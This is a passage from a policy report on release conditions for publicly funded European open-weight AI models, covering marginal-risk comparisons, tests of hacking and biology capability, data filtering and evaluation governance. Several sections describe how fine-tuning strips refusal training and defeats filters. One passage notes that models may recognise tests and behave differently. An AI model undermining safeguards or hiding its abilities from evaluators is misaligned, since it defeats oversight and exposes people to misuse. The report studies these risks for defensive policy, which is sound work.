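The case for a condition is strongest when a model is clearly ahead of the alternatives. If a European consortium had finished a model with GLM-5.3's hacking skills in June 2026, when GLM-5.2 was the strongest alternative, immediate release would have given attackers those skills about two months before Z.ai did. Two months is a meaningful amount of time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in at most five months, or over 2,000 a month, though finding a flaw is only the first step in getting everyone to fix it.

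By September, the same imaginary model would have only matched what was already available, and holding it back longer would have achieved little. A funder should therefore compare the model with those available on the planned release date, not those available when it signed the grant. A fixed review every six months could be too slow, so the consortium should be able to ask for a new decision as soon as someone else publishes a comparable model.

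European projects are unlikely to lead the world in general ability soon, but they could unintentionally get ahead in one area. Z.ai wanted a better coding agent and deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai did not intend the model to more than double its predecessor's score for building attacks. A project's stated aims are therefore poor evidence of whether its model will get ahead in a particular area.

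### Small languages and published recipes

A model that is behind in everything else may be the best available in a small European language. Saxe warns in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could fine-tune open-weight models to run long scams in convincing everyday language, with little human supervision. If the models criminals can download today write clumsy Latvian, a Latvian pensioner has some chance of noticing the scam. OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA both aim for models that write better Latvian, which could make such scams harder to notice and could also help someone produce political propaganda.

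Tests in English would miss this risk, and a model far below the AI Act's compute threshold could pose it. But Saxe's warning is a forecast that no measurements support, and scammers may already get adequate results from other models. A release condition is also a poor remedy, because writing good Latvian is one of the reasons for funding the model. Evaluators could test how well the model deceives volunteers in each language and warn banks and consumer agencies before release. That would be easier to justify than withholding the model from a whole language community.

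The other exception concerns training data and recipes. Testing the finished weights measures what that model can do, but not what another developer could do with the method used to train it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. Someone with Z.ai's data and training environments could try to produce the same gains in a stronger base model.

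A European consortium could therefore publish a weak model with a dangerous training recipe. Most of what fully open projects publish doesn't carry this risk. Cleaned web text in 24 languages, for example, won't make anyone's model good at hacking. The funder could separately review any data or training environments that reward finding vulnerabilities or solving sensitive biological problems, and let the project publish the rest.

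### Many small steps

The weakness of comparing a new model with existing ones is that every release raises the baseline. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the two institutes' tests, and Kimi K3 scored 32% a month later. A reviewer might have accepted that eight-point increase as modest. Five such increases would raise the score from 24% to 64%, though each reviewer would have approved only a modest one.

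Defenders of the marginal-risk test can reply that a European funder changes very little by withholding its model if several Chinese companies are about to release similar ones. That is true for a project that follows the leaders, but the argument is weaker when the leaders use it too, because each developer can then justify its release by pointing to another's.

Part of the problem comes from skipping part of the original test. In its second step, Kapoor and colleagues assess the risk that would exist without any open models, a baseline that doesn't rise with each release. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar protection. A provider can be excused from external evaluation by comparing its model with another only if that other model has already been shown to be safe.

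Funders could use both comparisons. Comparing the model with the best one already available to download shows what withholding it would achieve, so this comparison should matter most in the release decision. Comparing it with a world without open models shows how much risk has built up, and a large increase should lead governments to strengthen defences even if each project added little. A fixed limit on total risk would be simpler, but it could force a European project to withhold a model no more dangerous than one already on Hugging Face.

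### What would settle it

For biology, the most useful evidence would come from a trial like the earlier virology example, but with harmless laboratory tasks instead of problems. One group of volunteers would have only a search engine, a second would also have the best downloadable model, and a third would have an adapted copy of the new model. Comparing the second and third groups would measure the new model's marginal contribution, while comparing the first and third would also capture the small contributions of all the earlier models.

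The number of volunteers depends on how small a difference the funder wants to detect. Suppose half of the second group succeeds. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the trial would need roughly this many people in each group:

| Success rate with the new model | Volunteers per group |
|---|---|
| 75% | 55 |
| 60% | 385 |
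| 52% | 9,800 |

It is therefore feasible to detect a large increase, but practically impossible to detect a small one. A trial of 55 people per group that found no significant difference would not show that the model added nothing. Several models in a row could each add a small increase that such trials miss, which is another reason to keep the group that has only a search engine.

Hacking is easier to measure because the models can make the attempts themselves, and each attempt on AISI's network costs tens of dollars. A more realistic target, with active defenders and alarms, would improve the test most. Every model should also get the same budget and equally careful preparation. AISI didn't optimise its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated their abilities.

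Tests cannot show how many people will misuse a model. To find out, police and security companies would have to record which model an attacker used, open or closed, whenever they could identify it. If GLM-5.3 still rarely appeared in those records after a year or two, Lambert would have a much stronger case than he had after a month.

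## Whether tests and safeguards still count once weights are public

Supporters of pre-release evaluation assume that tests on the developer's computers can predict what other people will be able to do with the model on theirs. If the tests can't, evaluation mostly delays release, and a funder has to choose between publishing models without knowing their risks and keeping the most capable ones closed.

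Refusal training, a common safeguard, fails once weights are public because anyone can undo it by training the model further. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Separate filters that block harmful questions or answers are even easier to remove, because users can choose not to run them.

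Tse and colleagues add that testing the unmodified model gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so testers need to find out what somebody could make the model do.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous the model could become if an attacker retrained it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining private copies of a nearly finished version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with a skilled team and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not have built it from scratch.

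The biology copy no longer refused requests and was given extra training in using the web. The hacking copy was trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions. The researchers compared the biology copy with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. They compared the hacking copy only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

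On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the safety-trained gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the approximate score of human experts. Testing only the version that OpenAI planned to publish would not have revealed this capability.

The other biology results were less alarming. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the rest, and it was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often only by a little.

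Retraining hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking. The retrained copy scored below o3 on the competition puzzles, and no model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. The copy managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, and retraining on hacking did not fix these general weaknesses. The researchers estimated that the copy would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone looking for flaws in software on their own computer could make that many tries, but on a live network somebody would probably notice the attempts.

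According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to publish. OpenAI did not release the retrained copies.

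OpenAI was testing its own product, but the researchers did not retrain the competing open-weight models, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead. Because that bias worked against OpenAI, their conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk in August 2025 seems sound. The study is less convincing as an estimate of the worst case, because the researchers used fairly little training material and basic tools, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had left out of the original training. They admit that a better attack might have drawn more capability from the model.

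As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of a published test of this kind for only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss. A public consortium would find the test hard to repeat because OpenAI used its best in-house training methods. A consortium with weaker methods would get lower scores and could attribute them to the model's safety rather than to its own inexperience.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

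Some researchers hope to build safeguards that further training cannot easily remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed text related to biological threats from the training data.

Their filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version discarded everything it flagged, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

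The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics, and the researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, reading or common sense. The effect withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining the filtered models on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the main alternative the researchers tested.

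The filter did not help when the researchers gave a model a scientific abstract that contained the answer, because the filtered models could read it and respond correctly. A second safeguard, added after training, made them much worse at this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied texts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could also read it without the model. That is only partly reassuring, because a model might explain a paper that a beginner could not follow.

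Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for general behaviour, such as producing abusive text. It would probably do little to stop a model from writing scam messages in Latvian.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot. Each of their retraining attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. They think an attacker would find it harder to collect good training text, since the fairly harmless datasets and tests used in this research cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, the protection depends heavily on what happens to the text the filter removes.

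It is also uncertain whether the result holds for much larger models. The usual estimate of training compute for one of these models is:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about one 440th of the AI Act's upper threshold.

### Later results

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a stronger version of the idea at EPFL, one of the institutions behind Apertus. They filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the discarded text to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

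The researchers measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed roughly 100,000 tokens, while one with active suppression needed 2.1 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so active suppression may work better as models grow. General ability hardly declined, but the model got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

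Filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where its effect lasted through 300 million tokens. The two studies are hard to compare because one measured how well a model predicts medical text and the other measured how well it answers questions on particular topics. A funder assessing a claim of "tamper resistance" should check what the researchers measured.

The original result is also in dispute. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the filtered models' advantage could disappear under different conditions. They conclude that removing information does not guarantee resistance to tampering.

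OpenAI also had a discouraging result with filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well at biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without that reduction. Casper and colleagues suspect that how well filtering works depends on how developers do it.

Their survey lists 16 unsolved problems, several of which would be especially hard for a European project. EUROPA would have to filter text in all 24 official EU languages, and nobody has a dependable way to do that. Filtering may not suit hacking knowledge, because network defenders need much of what attackers know. Models may also work out dangerous facts from harmless text. And a developer may discover that its filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and by then EUROPA would have used most of its year on the supercomputers.

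Casper and colleagues also found that tamper-resistant training methods are much weaker in outside tests than their inventors report. The inventors often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside attackers have usually broken the methods within several hundred training steps. A funder should give such a claim little weight until outsiders have attacked the model.

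### Checkpoints and discarded text

A fully open project can weaken its own safeguards through the other things it publishes:

| What the project publishes | Refusal training | Data filter |
|---|---|---|
| Finished assistant | Present, but removable | Still works, as far as it did before |
| Checkpoints from before safety training | Absent | Still works if the project filtered from the start |
| Training text that the filter kept | No effect | No effect |
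| Text that the filter discarded | No effect | Much easier to undo |
| Original text collection and exact filter | No effect | Outsiders can recreate the discarded text |

A checkpoint from before safety training is unprotected, like Prelude's unfiltered base model. Publishing it adds fairly little danger if the finished weights are also public, because it mainly saves attackers the work of removing the refusals. But a consortium that kept its assistant behind an API for safety reasons and still published the late checkpoints would give away most of what it was trying to protect.

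A data filter protects all of a project's checkpoints only if the project applies it from the beginning of training. Filtering only the final phase would leave all earlier checkpoints unprotected. Active suppression has a similar problem. Glarou and Jaggi found that starting it later in training made the suppressed knowledge harder to restore, but checkpoints saved before it started would be unprotected. The advantage of starting late was smaller in their larger models. At 521 million parameters, an early start kept about 85% of the resistance of a late one, so starting early would suit a project that wants to publish checkpoints throughout training.

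Publishing the text that the filter kept should be safe in this respect, because the filter has removed most of what an attacker would need. The discarded text, however, would give an attacker a ready-made collection of the material that O'Brien and colleagues consider hard to obtain. They released their models and code but, as a precaution, withheld "our dataset of filtered pretraining data", presumably meaning the removed documents.

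This creates a problem for projects that promise full reproducibility, as Domyn has for EUROPA. Anyone with the original collection and the exact filter can run the filter and keep what it removes. The consortium could instead publish the kept text and describe the filter in general terms, with its error rates. Outside researchers could then repeat the training but not the filtering, and a few vetted ones could check the filter on the consortium's machines. This would only slow down an attacker looking for ordinary web pages, which are already public, but it would protect specialist or government material much better.

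The grant has to allow for this. Discarded text might count as research data under Horizon Europe's standard terms, so the project should write an exception for it into its data management plan at the start. The plan also needs an exception for the evaluation, because retrained copies like OpenAI's could be the most dangerous models the project ever makes. A promise to publish all evaluation materials should not cover those copies.

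### How far to trust a good result

Even a wealthy company with full control of its models has trouble proving that they are safe. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

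The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but redacted nothing.

The review is relevant to open models, even though it concerns misalignment rather than misuse and Anthropic's models are closed. A developer can defend a model either by showing that it is unable to do serious harm or by pointing to its safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer has to rely on the first argument. METR found that argument more convincing even for closed models, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

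It can also be hard to tell when a model has become too capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company and a reviewer with access to its internal data can disagree about that, a funder should not let a release depend on whether a model scores 69 or 70.

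Tests can understate a model's abilities, for example because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Retraining a model to perform as well as possible, as OpenAI did, probably reduces this problem but may not remove it.

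Evaluators may also use too little computing power. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of AI safety researchers, criticizes tests that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployments. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported that larger computing budgets reveal higher success rates in hacking tasks, according to the title of a study cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. But more computing power does not always help. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer each biology question many times and took the most common answer, its scores did not improve.

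The weights also stay public while tools and training methods improve. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra training and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable than advertised. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a recent example, since its hacking skills come from new post-training on the same base as GLM-5.2. Anyone testing GLM-5.2 in June would have had to anticipate what better training could do with weights that were already public.

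The safety margin only has to cover likely progress during the months when the new model would be among the best available. For a model at the level of Mistral's Large 4, that margin could be small.

### Results that would justify relying on a test

The best evidence would be a retrained model that stays well below the danger level even when the testers try much harder. Suppose the danger level is 70 points and the model scores 40. If doubling the training and the number of attempts raises the score only to 41, a stronger attacker is unlikely to reach 70. If it raises the score to 50, the testers stopped too early.

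A model that fails all 100 independent attempts at an attack could still have a true success rate of about 3%, by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. That is feasible for many automated hacking tasks, but not for laboratory trials with volunteers.

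The testers should also prove that they can find a hidden ability. A funder could give them a model that another team has trained to hide its skill at some harmless task. If they failed to bring out that skill, their low score for EUROPA would mean little. A second team should then try to beat the first team's score on EUROPA. Both teams should also retrain the best downloadable model in the same way, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.

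A filter or other built-in safeguard should count in favour of release only if it survives attacks by outsiders, including attacks that supply the texts the filter removed, in a model about the size of the one being released. None of the filtering studies from 2025 and 2026 comes close to showing this for a model like EUROPA. Filtering takes few resources and is still a reasonable extra precaution for a model that would pass the test without it, but it is a poor reason to publish a model that would fail.

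One advantage of open weights is that anyone can repeat the test after release. A funder could pay for new attacks on the same model after six and twelve months and check whether the scores stay within the original margin. If they did for several models in a row, the next evaluation would deserve more trust. Otherwise, the funder would have reason to require a wider margin before any further release.

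## Who should decide on release, and who pays

Even a good test doesn't settle who decides whether the result justifies publishing the weights, or who pays for the work. The AI Act leaves the decision to the provider, under the AI Office's supervision. A funder could rely on that arrangement or add its own release condition.

### Reasons to leave it to the AI Act

The Act already requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it and reduce its risks, so a funder's condition on release could duplicate that work or contradict it. For example, the AI Office might raise no objection to a consortium's risk assessment, while the funder uses a different benchmark and refuses to allow release. The consortium could then lawfully publish the model, but would breach its contract by doing so.

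Funders also know little about testing AI. Their programme officers mostly check budgets and deliverables, so funders would have to hire outside evaluators. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even more limited. If funders competed with the regulator for these evaluators, they could slow its work.

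A further approval also takes time, and OpenEuroLLM released its first model four months late even without that step. A university consortium that had to pay for tests might train a smaller model or none. The public could also mistake a funder's approval for a safety certificate, which no funder could honestly give.

### What a funder can do that the regulator cannot

The Act does not require a provider to wait for the AI Office before publishing weights, even though nobody can withdraw them afterwards. A funder can add this requirement to the funding contract before training starts.

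The contract can also guarantee evaluators access to a model. It could require a public project to give them its weights months before release, with no negotiation. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did.

Only the funder can decide what happens to the grant if the model fails its tests, because the AI Act has no rule on whether a consortium that withholds its weights has delivered what it promised. The funder can also pay for the tests and apply its own rules to capable models below the Act's compute threshold.

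The objection about duplication is fair, but it mostly concerns repeated tests, and the AI Office and the funder can use the same test results. The AI Office would use them to decide whether the provider is obeying the law, and the funder would use them to decide what the project must publish as a condition of funding. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, following the Code of Practice reduces a provider's administrative burden. A funder could therefore require projects above the threshold to follow the Code, and use the same evidence for its own decision.

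The Code allows funders to influence release decisions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory's safety framework to describe whether and how outside bodies, including governments, influence its decision to release a model. A funder's release condition would go in that description. A small consortium could start from METR's free, public-domain template for such frameworks (METR, 2025).

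A release condition therefore seems worthwhile if the funder pays for outside expertise and accepts evidence that the project already has to produce. The critics would be right if the funder set up a parallel testing regime.

### The Commission as sponsor and supervisor

The Commission chose EUROPA as the winner of a flagship contest. If the model crosses the threshold, the same Commission will judge whether it poses systemic risk and whether Domyn has dealt with that risk. It could fine Domyn if it finds that Domyn has not.

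The European Commission staff who regulate AI work in the same office as those who promote it. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists one unit for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. The other four units cover robotics and AI excellence, innovation policy, health, and AI for societal good. The office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, supports work on innovation and adoption as well as model testing, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In a July press release, the European Commission (2026) called for continued investment in "sovereign advanced AI capabilities" and, a few lines later, described the AI Act as protection against the risks of advanced models.

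The most awkward case would be a request from Domyn to exempt EUROPA from the systemic-risk class. Commission officials would face two pressures unrelated to how dangerous the model is. Granting the request would spare the Commission's own project a lot of work but embarrass the Commission as the project's sponsor, so it is hard to guess which way they would lean.

There is no sign that the AI Office has favoured a funded project, but combining promotion and regulation in one body has failed elsewhere. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress broke it up in 1974, largely because critics no longer trusted it to do both.

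A full split of this kind would need a new law, because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Smaller steps would not need one. The AI Office could keep everyone who worked on the contest away from EUROPA's file. This would take little effort, but both groups would still answer to the same senior managers. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, including members of its 60-person Scientific Panel. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair. If outsiders tested EUROPA and the Commission published its reasons for any decision on the model's classification, favouritism would be much easier to spot.

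The funding decision is easier to separate, because the Act does not prevent the Commission from letting outsiders decide whether a project has met its release condition. Giving that decision to EuroHPC would achieve little, since the Commission sits on EuroHPC's governing board and launched the contest with it.

### Who could run the tests

The AI Office is growing but could not evaluate every large public model itself. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). When enforcement began, the office's safety and compliance units together had 71 people, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.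 The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

The office has therefore hired contractors. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, they are to model risks, build tests that stay private to the Commission, and carry out complex evaluations on demand. The evaluations include red-teaming, in which testers attack the model, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful.

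*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces a three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the work with SecureBio and SaferAI. In November, Capgemini, a French technology and consulting company, announced a similar role for hacking risks. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) lists Capgemini's partners as the consulting firm Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. The consortium will develop evaluation tools and assess models on demand. Technopolis Group is doing equivalent work on sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a model.

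These teams would be good candidates to test publicly funded models, since they already know what the AI Office looks for. Keeping the tests private also prevents a project from training its model on the questions. But the funder would have to check for conflicts of interest, because a consulting firm may have other business with a consortium's members.

National institutes could help too. LNE would suit EUROPA, whose members are Italian and German. The UK's AI Security Institute has more experience with open-weight models than most, but it is outside the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen called in the autumn for national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely. A shared list of evaluators that any European funder could hire would be a modest first step.

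### What an evaluation costs

Public prices for a complete evaluation of one model are hard to find, so the AI Office's contracts are the best substitute. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the whole tender is worth €9.08 million and has six parts, and *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* breaks it down by risk. The table compares these sums with OpenEuroLLM's total cost of €37.4 million.

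| Item | Cost | Share of OpenEuroLLM's cost |
|---|---|---|
| All six parts of the tender | €9.08 million | 24% |
| Hacking risks | €2 million | 5.3% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | 4.8% |
| One year's work on both of these areas | About €1.3 million | 3.4% |
| 3,000 automated attacks on AISI's simulated network | About $140,000 | Under 0.4% |

The one-year figure assumes that both contracts run for three years with even spending. It is probably too high for a single model, because the contractors are building tools for use on many models. But it leaves out officials' salaries, and a large trial with volunteers or a second team of testers could add a lot. The last row multiplies two earlier figures, the $46 cost per attempt with GLM-5.2 and the 3,000 failed attempts needed to show a very low success rate.

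For a project of OpenEuroLLM's size, a serious evaluation might take 3–5% of the budget. A funder could reasonably pay that, but a university consortium that had not budgeted for it would struggle to. Most of OpenEuroLLM's partners would have had to cover half of any testing bill themselves. EUROPA's prize is supercomputer time, which can't be used to pay evaluators' salaries.

The tests also need computing time. If EUROPA's allocation were just enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, retraining the model with 1% of that compute would take up the whole allocation for nearly four days. The project should get that time in addition to its allocation. According to OpenEuroLLM, its coordinator, Jan Hajič, said in March that securing enough compute for the final models was still a significant challenge.

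The right length for the tests is partly a guess. Mistral planned three weeks for Large 4. Retraining, attacks by a second team and a trial with volunteers would take longer, but 12 weeks seems achievable if the evaluators prepare everything while the model is still training.

### Who owns the decision in a consortium

A company's chief executive can stop a release. OpenEuroLLM, by contrast, has 20 partners, with a coordinator at Charles University and a co-lead at the company AMD Silo AI. A consortium's coordinator is usually the provider under the AI Act, but that status gives the coordinator no power over the staff of a computing centre in another country.

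On 28 October, the Commission published guidance on this part of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities that a provider must assign. A loose consortium could share them out like this:

| Responsibility | Roughly what it involves | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ownership | Managing the risk and answering for the result | One named person at the coordinator |
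| Support and monitoring | Helping the owner and keeping track of the risk | A safety team drawn from the technical partners |
| Oversight | Supervising the owner | A small board of senior managers from the partners |
| Assurance | Checking independently that the process works | An organisation outside the consortium |

The owner needs effective control over publication, because any researcher with a copy of the weights can upload them in an afternoon. The partners should agree in writing that only the owner may authorise publication, and they should keep the final weights in as few places as possible. A vote of all 20 partners would be a poor alternative, because no particular partner would be accountable for the result and some might be waiting for the model so they can finish a product.

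The Code also requires a provider to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This may be the hardest requirement for a university to meet, because its share of a grant mostly pays for researchers. Funders could ask applicants for the four names and their budgets.

This should be easier for EUROPA, because Domyn leads a small consortium and can take responsibility for the release decision. Its two Fraunhofer partners are well qualified to provide assurance, but they are helping to build the model, so somebody else should provide it.

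### A model release condition

A funder has several options for each part of a condition:

| Element | Options |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Systemic-risk classification; a lower compute limit; a short screening test |
| Evaluator | The project itself; a firm the project hires; a firm or public institute the funder chooses |
| Standard | The provider's own criteria; fixed danger levels; comparison with the best downloadable model |
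| Decision-maker | The coordinator; a programme officer; an independent panel; the AI Office |
| Deadline | None; a fixed number of weeks |
| No decision in time | Automatic release; continued secrecy; referral to a senior official |
| Appeal | Courts only; a second panel; a new decision when circumstances change |
| Reasons | Confidential; a public summary; a full report without dangerous details |
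| Costs | The project pays; both share; the funder pays |

The following draft chooses among them:

1. The project gives a short screening test to any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and to any model that it deliberately trains in hacking or sensitive biology. A full evaluation follows if the AI Act classes the model as posing systemic risk, or if the model comes close to the best downloadable one in a dangerous area.
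2. The funder chooses an evaluator with no stake in the project. The evaluator receives everything the project plans to publish, and may retrain the weights.
3. Before the main training run, the project and the funder agree on danger levels and a margin. In each area, the retrained model must either stay below the danger level or beat the best downloadable model, retrained in the same way, by no more than the margin.
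4. A panel of three independent experts decides. The project keeps the weights private until the panel approves their release. Approval does not show that the release complies with the AI Act.
5. The evaluator finishes a screening test in two weeks and a full evaluation in ten. The panel then has two weeks to decide.
6. If the panel misses its deadline, the weights stay private and a named senior official from another department decides within two weeks. The funder covers the project's extra costs for as long as the delay lasts.
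7. The project may ask a second panel to review a refusal. It may also ask for a new decision every six months, or as soon as someone publishes a comparable model.
8. The panel publishes its decision, the scores and any dissent, without details that would help an attacker.
9. The funder pays for the evaluation and provides the computing time. If the panel refuses release, the funder still treats the model as delivered.

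The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a judgement. It would exempt Prelude but cover the larger version of Apertus and even the sparsest design for EUROPA discussed earlier. The funder would have to raise the limit as training gets cheaper.

The AI Office would be the simplest decision-maker, but choosing it would give the Commission a third role in EUROPA and turn a supervisor into a licensing authority, which the Act was not designed to do. An expert panel would have some precedent, since SPRIND already lets an international jury decide at the end of each stage which AI teams continue. The senior official could come from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

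Making the funder pay for its own delays gives officials a reason to decide instead of asking for one more test. If a withheld model counts as delivered, the consortium doesn't lose money by honestly reporting a bad result.

Publishing the reasons should take little extra work for a project that follows the Code, because signatories already have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*).

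### Where the condition would go

The call text is the best place for the main terms, because applicants can then budget for the tests and decide whether to apply. The grant agreement must repeat these terms to make them enforceable. A standard annex would cover every project in a programme, but the Commission changes those annexes slowly, and most research projects will never train a large model.

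A supercomputer access agreement would cover projects that receive computing time but no grant. The host could also release the time in stages, for instance holding back the last part until the project has agreed on danger levels. But unless the agreement explicitly covered later training, it might not apply to a model that its developer finished elsewhere, as Domyn could do on Colosseum.

Prize rules can set the terms of release, just as a funding call can. The Large AI Grand Challenge set a precedent for accepting something other than public weights.

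EUROPA has already won its prize, so the Commission would need Domyn's consent to add a release condition unless the contract allows for new terms. Domyn might see an advantage in agreeing, because a published report from independent testers could help it persuade cautious customers such as banks. Its chief executive, Sharka, has named persuading European companies to adopt home-grown systems as one of the two main obstacles to European AI, according to 葉.

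### A trial run

Imagine a consortium like EUROPA that has signed the Code and accepted this condition. It plans a mixture-of-experts model with 500 billion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, and 18 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is just over the threshold, so both the Act and the condition apply. For hacking, the consortium and the funder set a danger level of 25% on a test of 500 attempts, with a margin of five percentage points.

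| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before training | The consortium notifies the Commission within two weeks of its estimate and confirms its safety framework within four weeks of that notice |
| Halfway through training | The evaluator screens a checkpoint and finds nothing unusual |
| 12 weeks before the planned release | The evaluator receives a nearly finished model and starts retraining it |
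| 2 weeks before | The evaluator reports low scores in biology but 32% in hacking, against 20% for the best downloadable model |
| Planned release date | The panel refuses to release the weights; the consortium publishes its papers and most of its data, and opens an API |
| 9 weeks after | Another developer publishes a model that scores 30% after the same retraining, and the consortium asks for a new decision |
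| 12 weeks after | The panel approves |

The consortium must complete its risk assessment under the Code before it opens the API, and update it before it uploads the weights.

The two sets of rules could still conflict at that point. The panel approves release of the weights because a rival has published something nearly as good, but the AI Office could object, since no rule in the Act makes a risk acceptable once someone else has created it. To reduce the chance of an objection, the consortium should write the same comparison into its safety framework before training and ask the office for its view then, while the plan is still easy to change.

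In this example, the condition delays the release of the weights by 12 weeks, which gives defenders time to prepare. The funder pays perhaps €1.3 million for the evaluation, plus the computing time. Whether this is worth the money depends on how many defenders use the API to find and fix flaws during those weeks, so the consortium should offer API access to hospitals and small software projects first.

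A sparser model that stayed under the Act's threshold would be much easier to release. If the two-week screening test showed that the model was well behind the best downloadable model in every dangerous area, the panel could approve it in time for the planned release.
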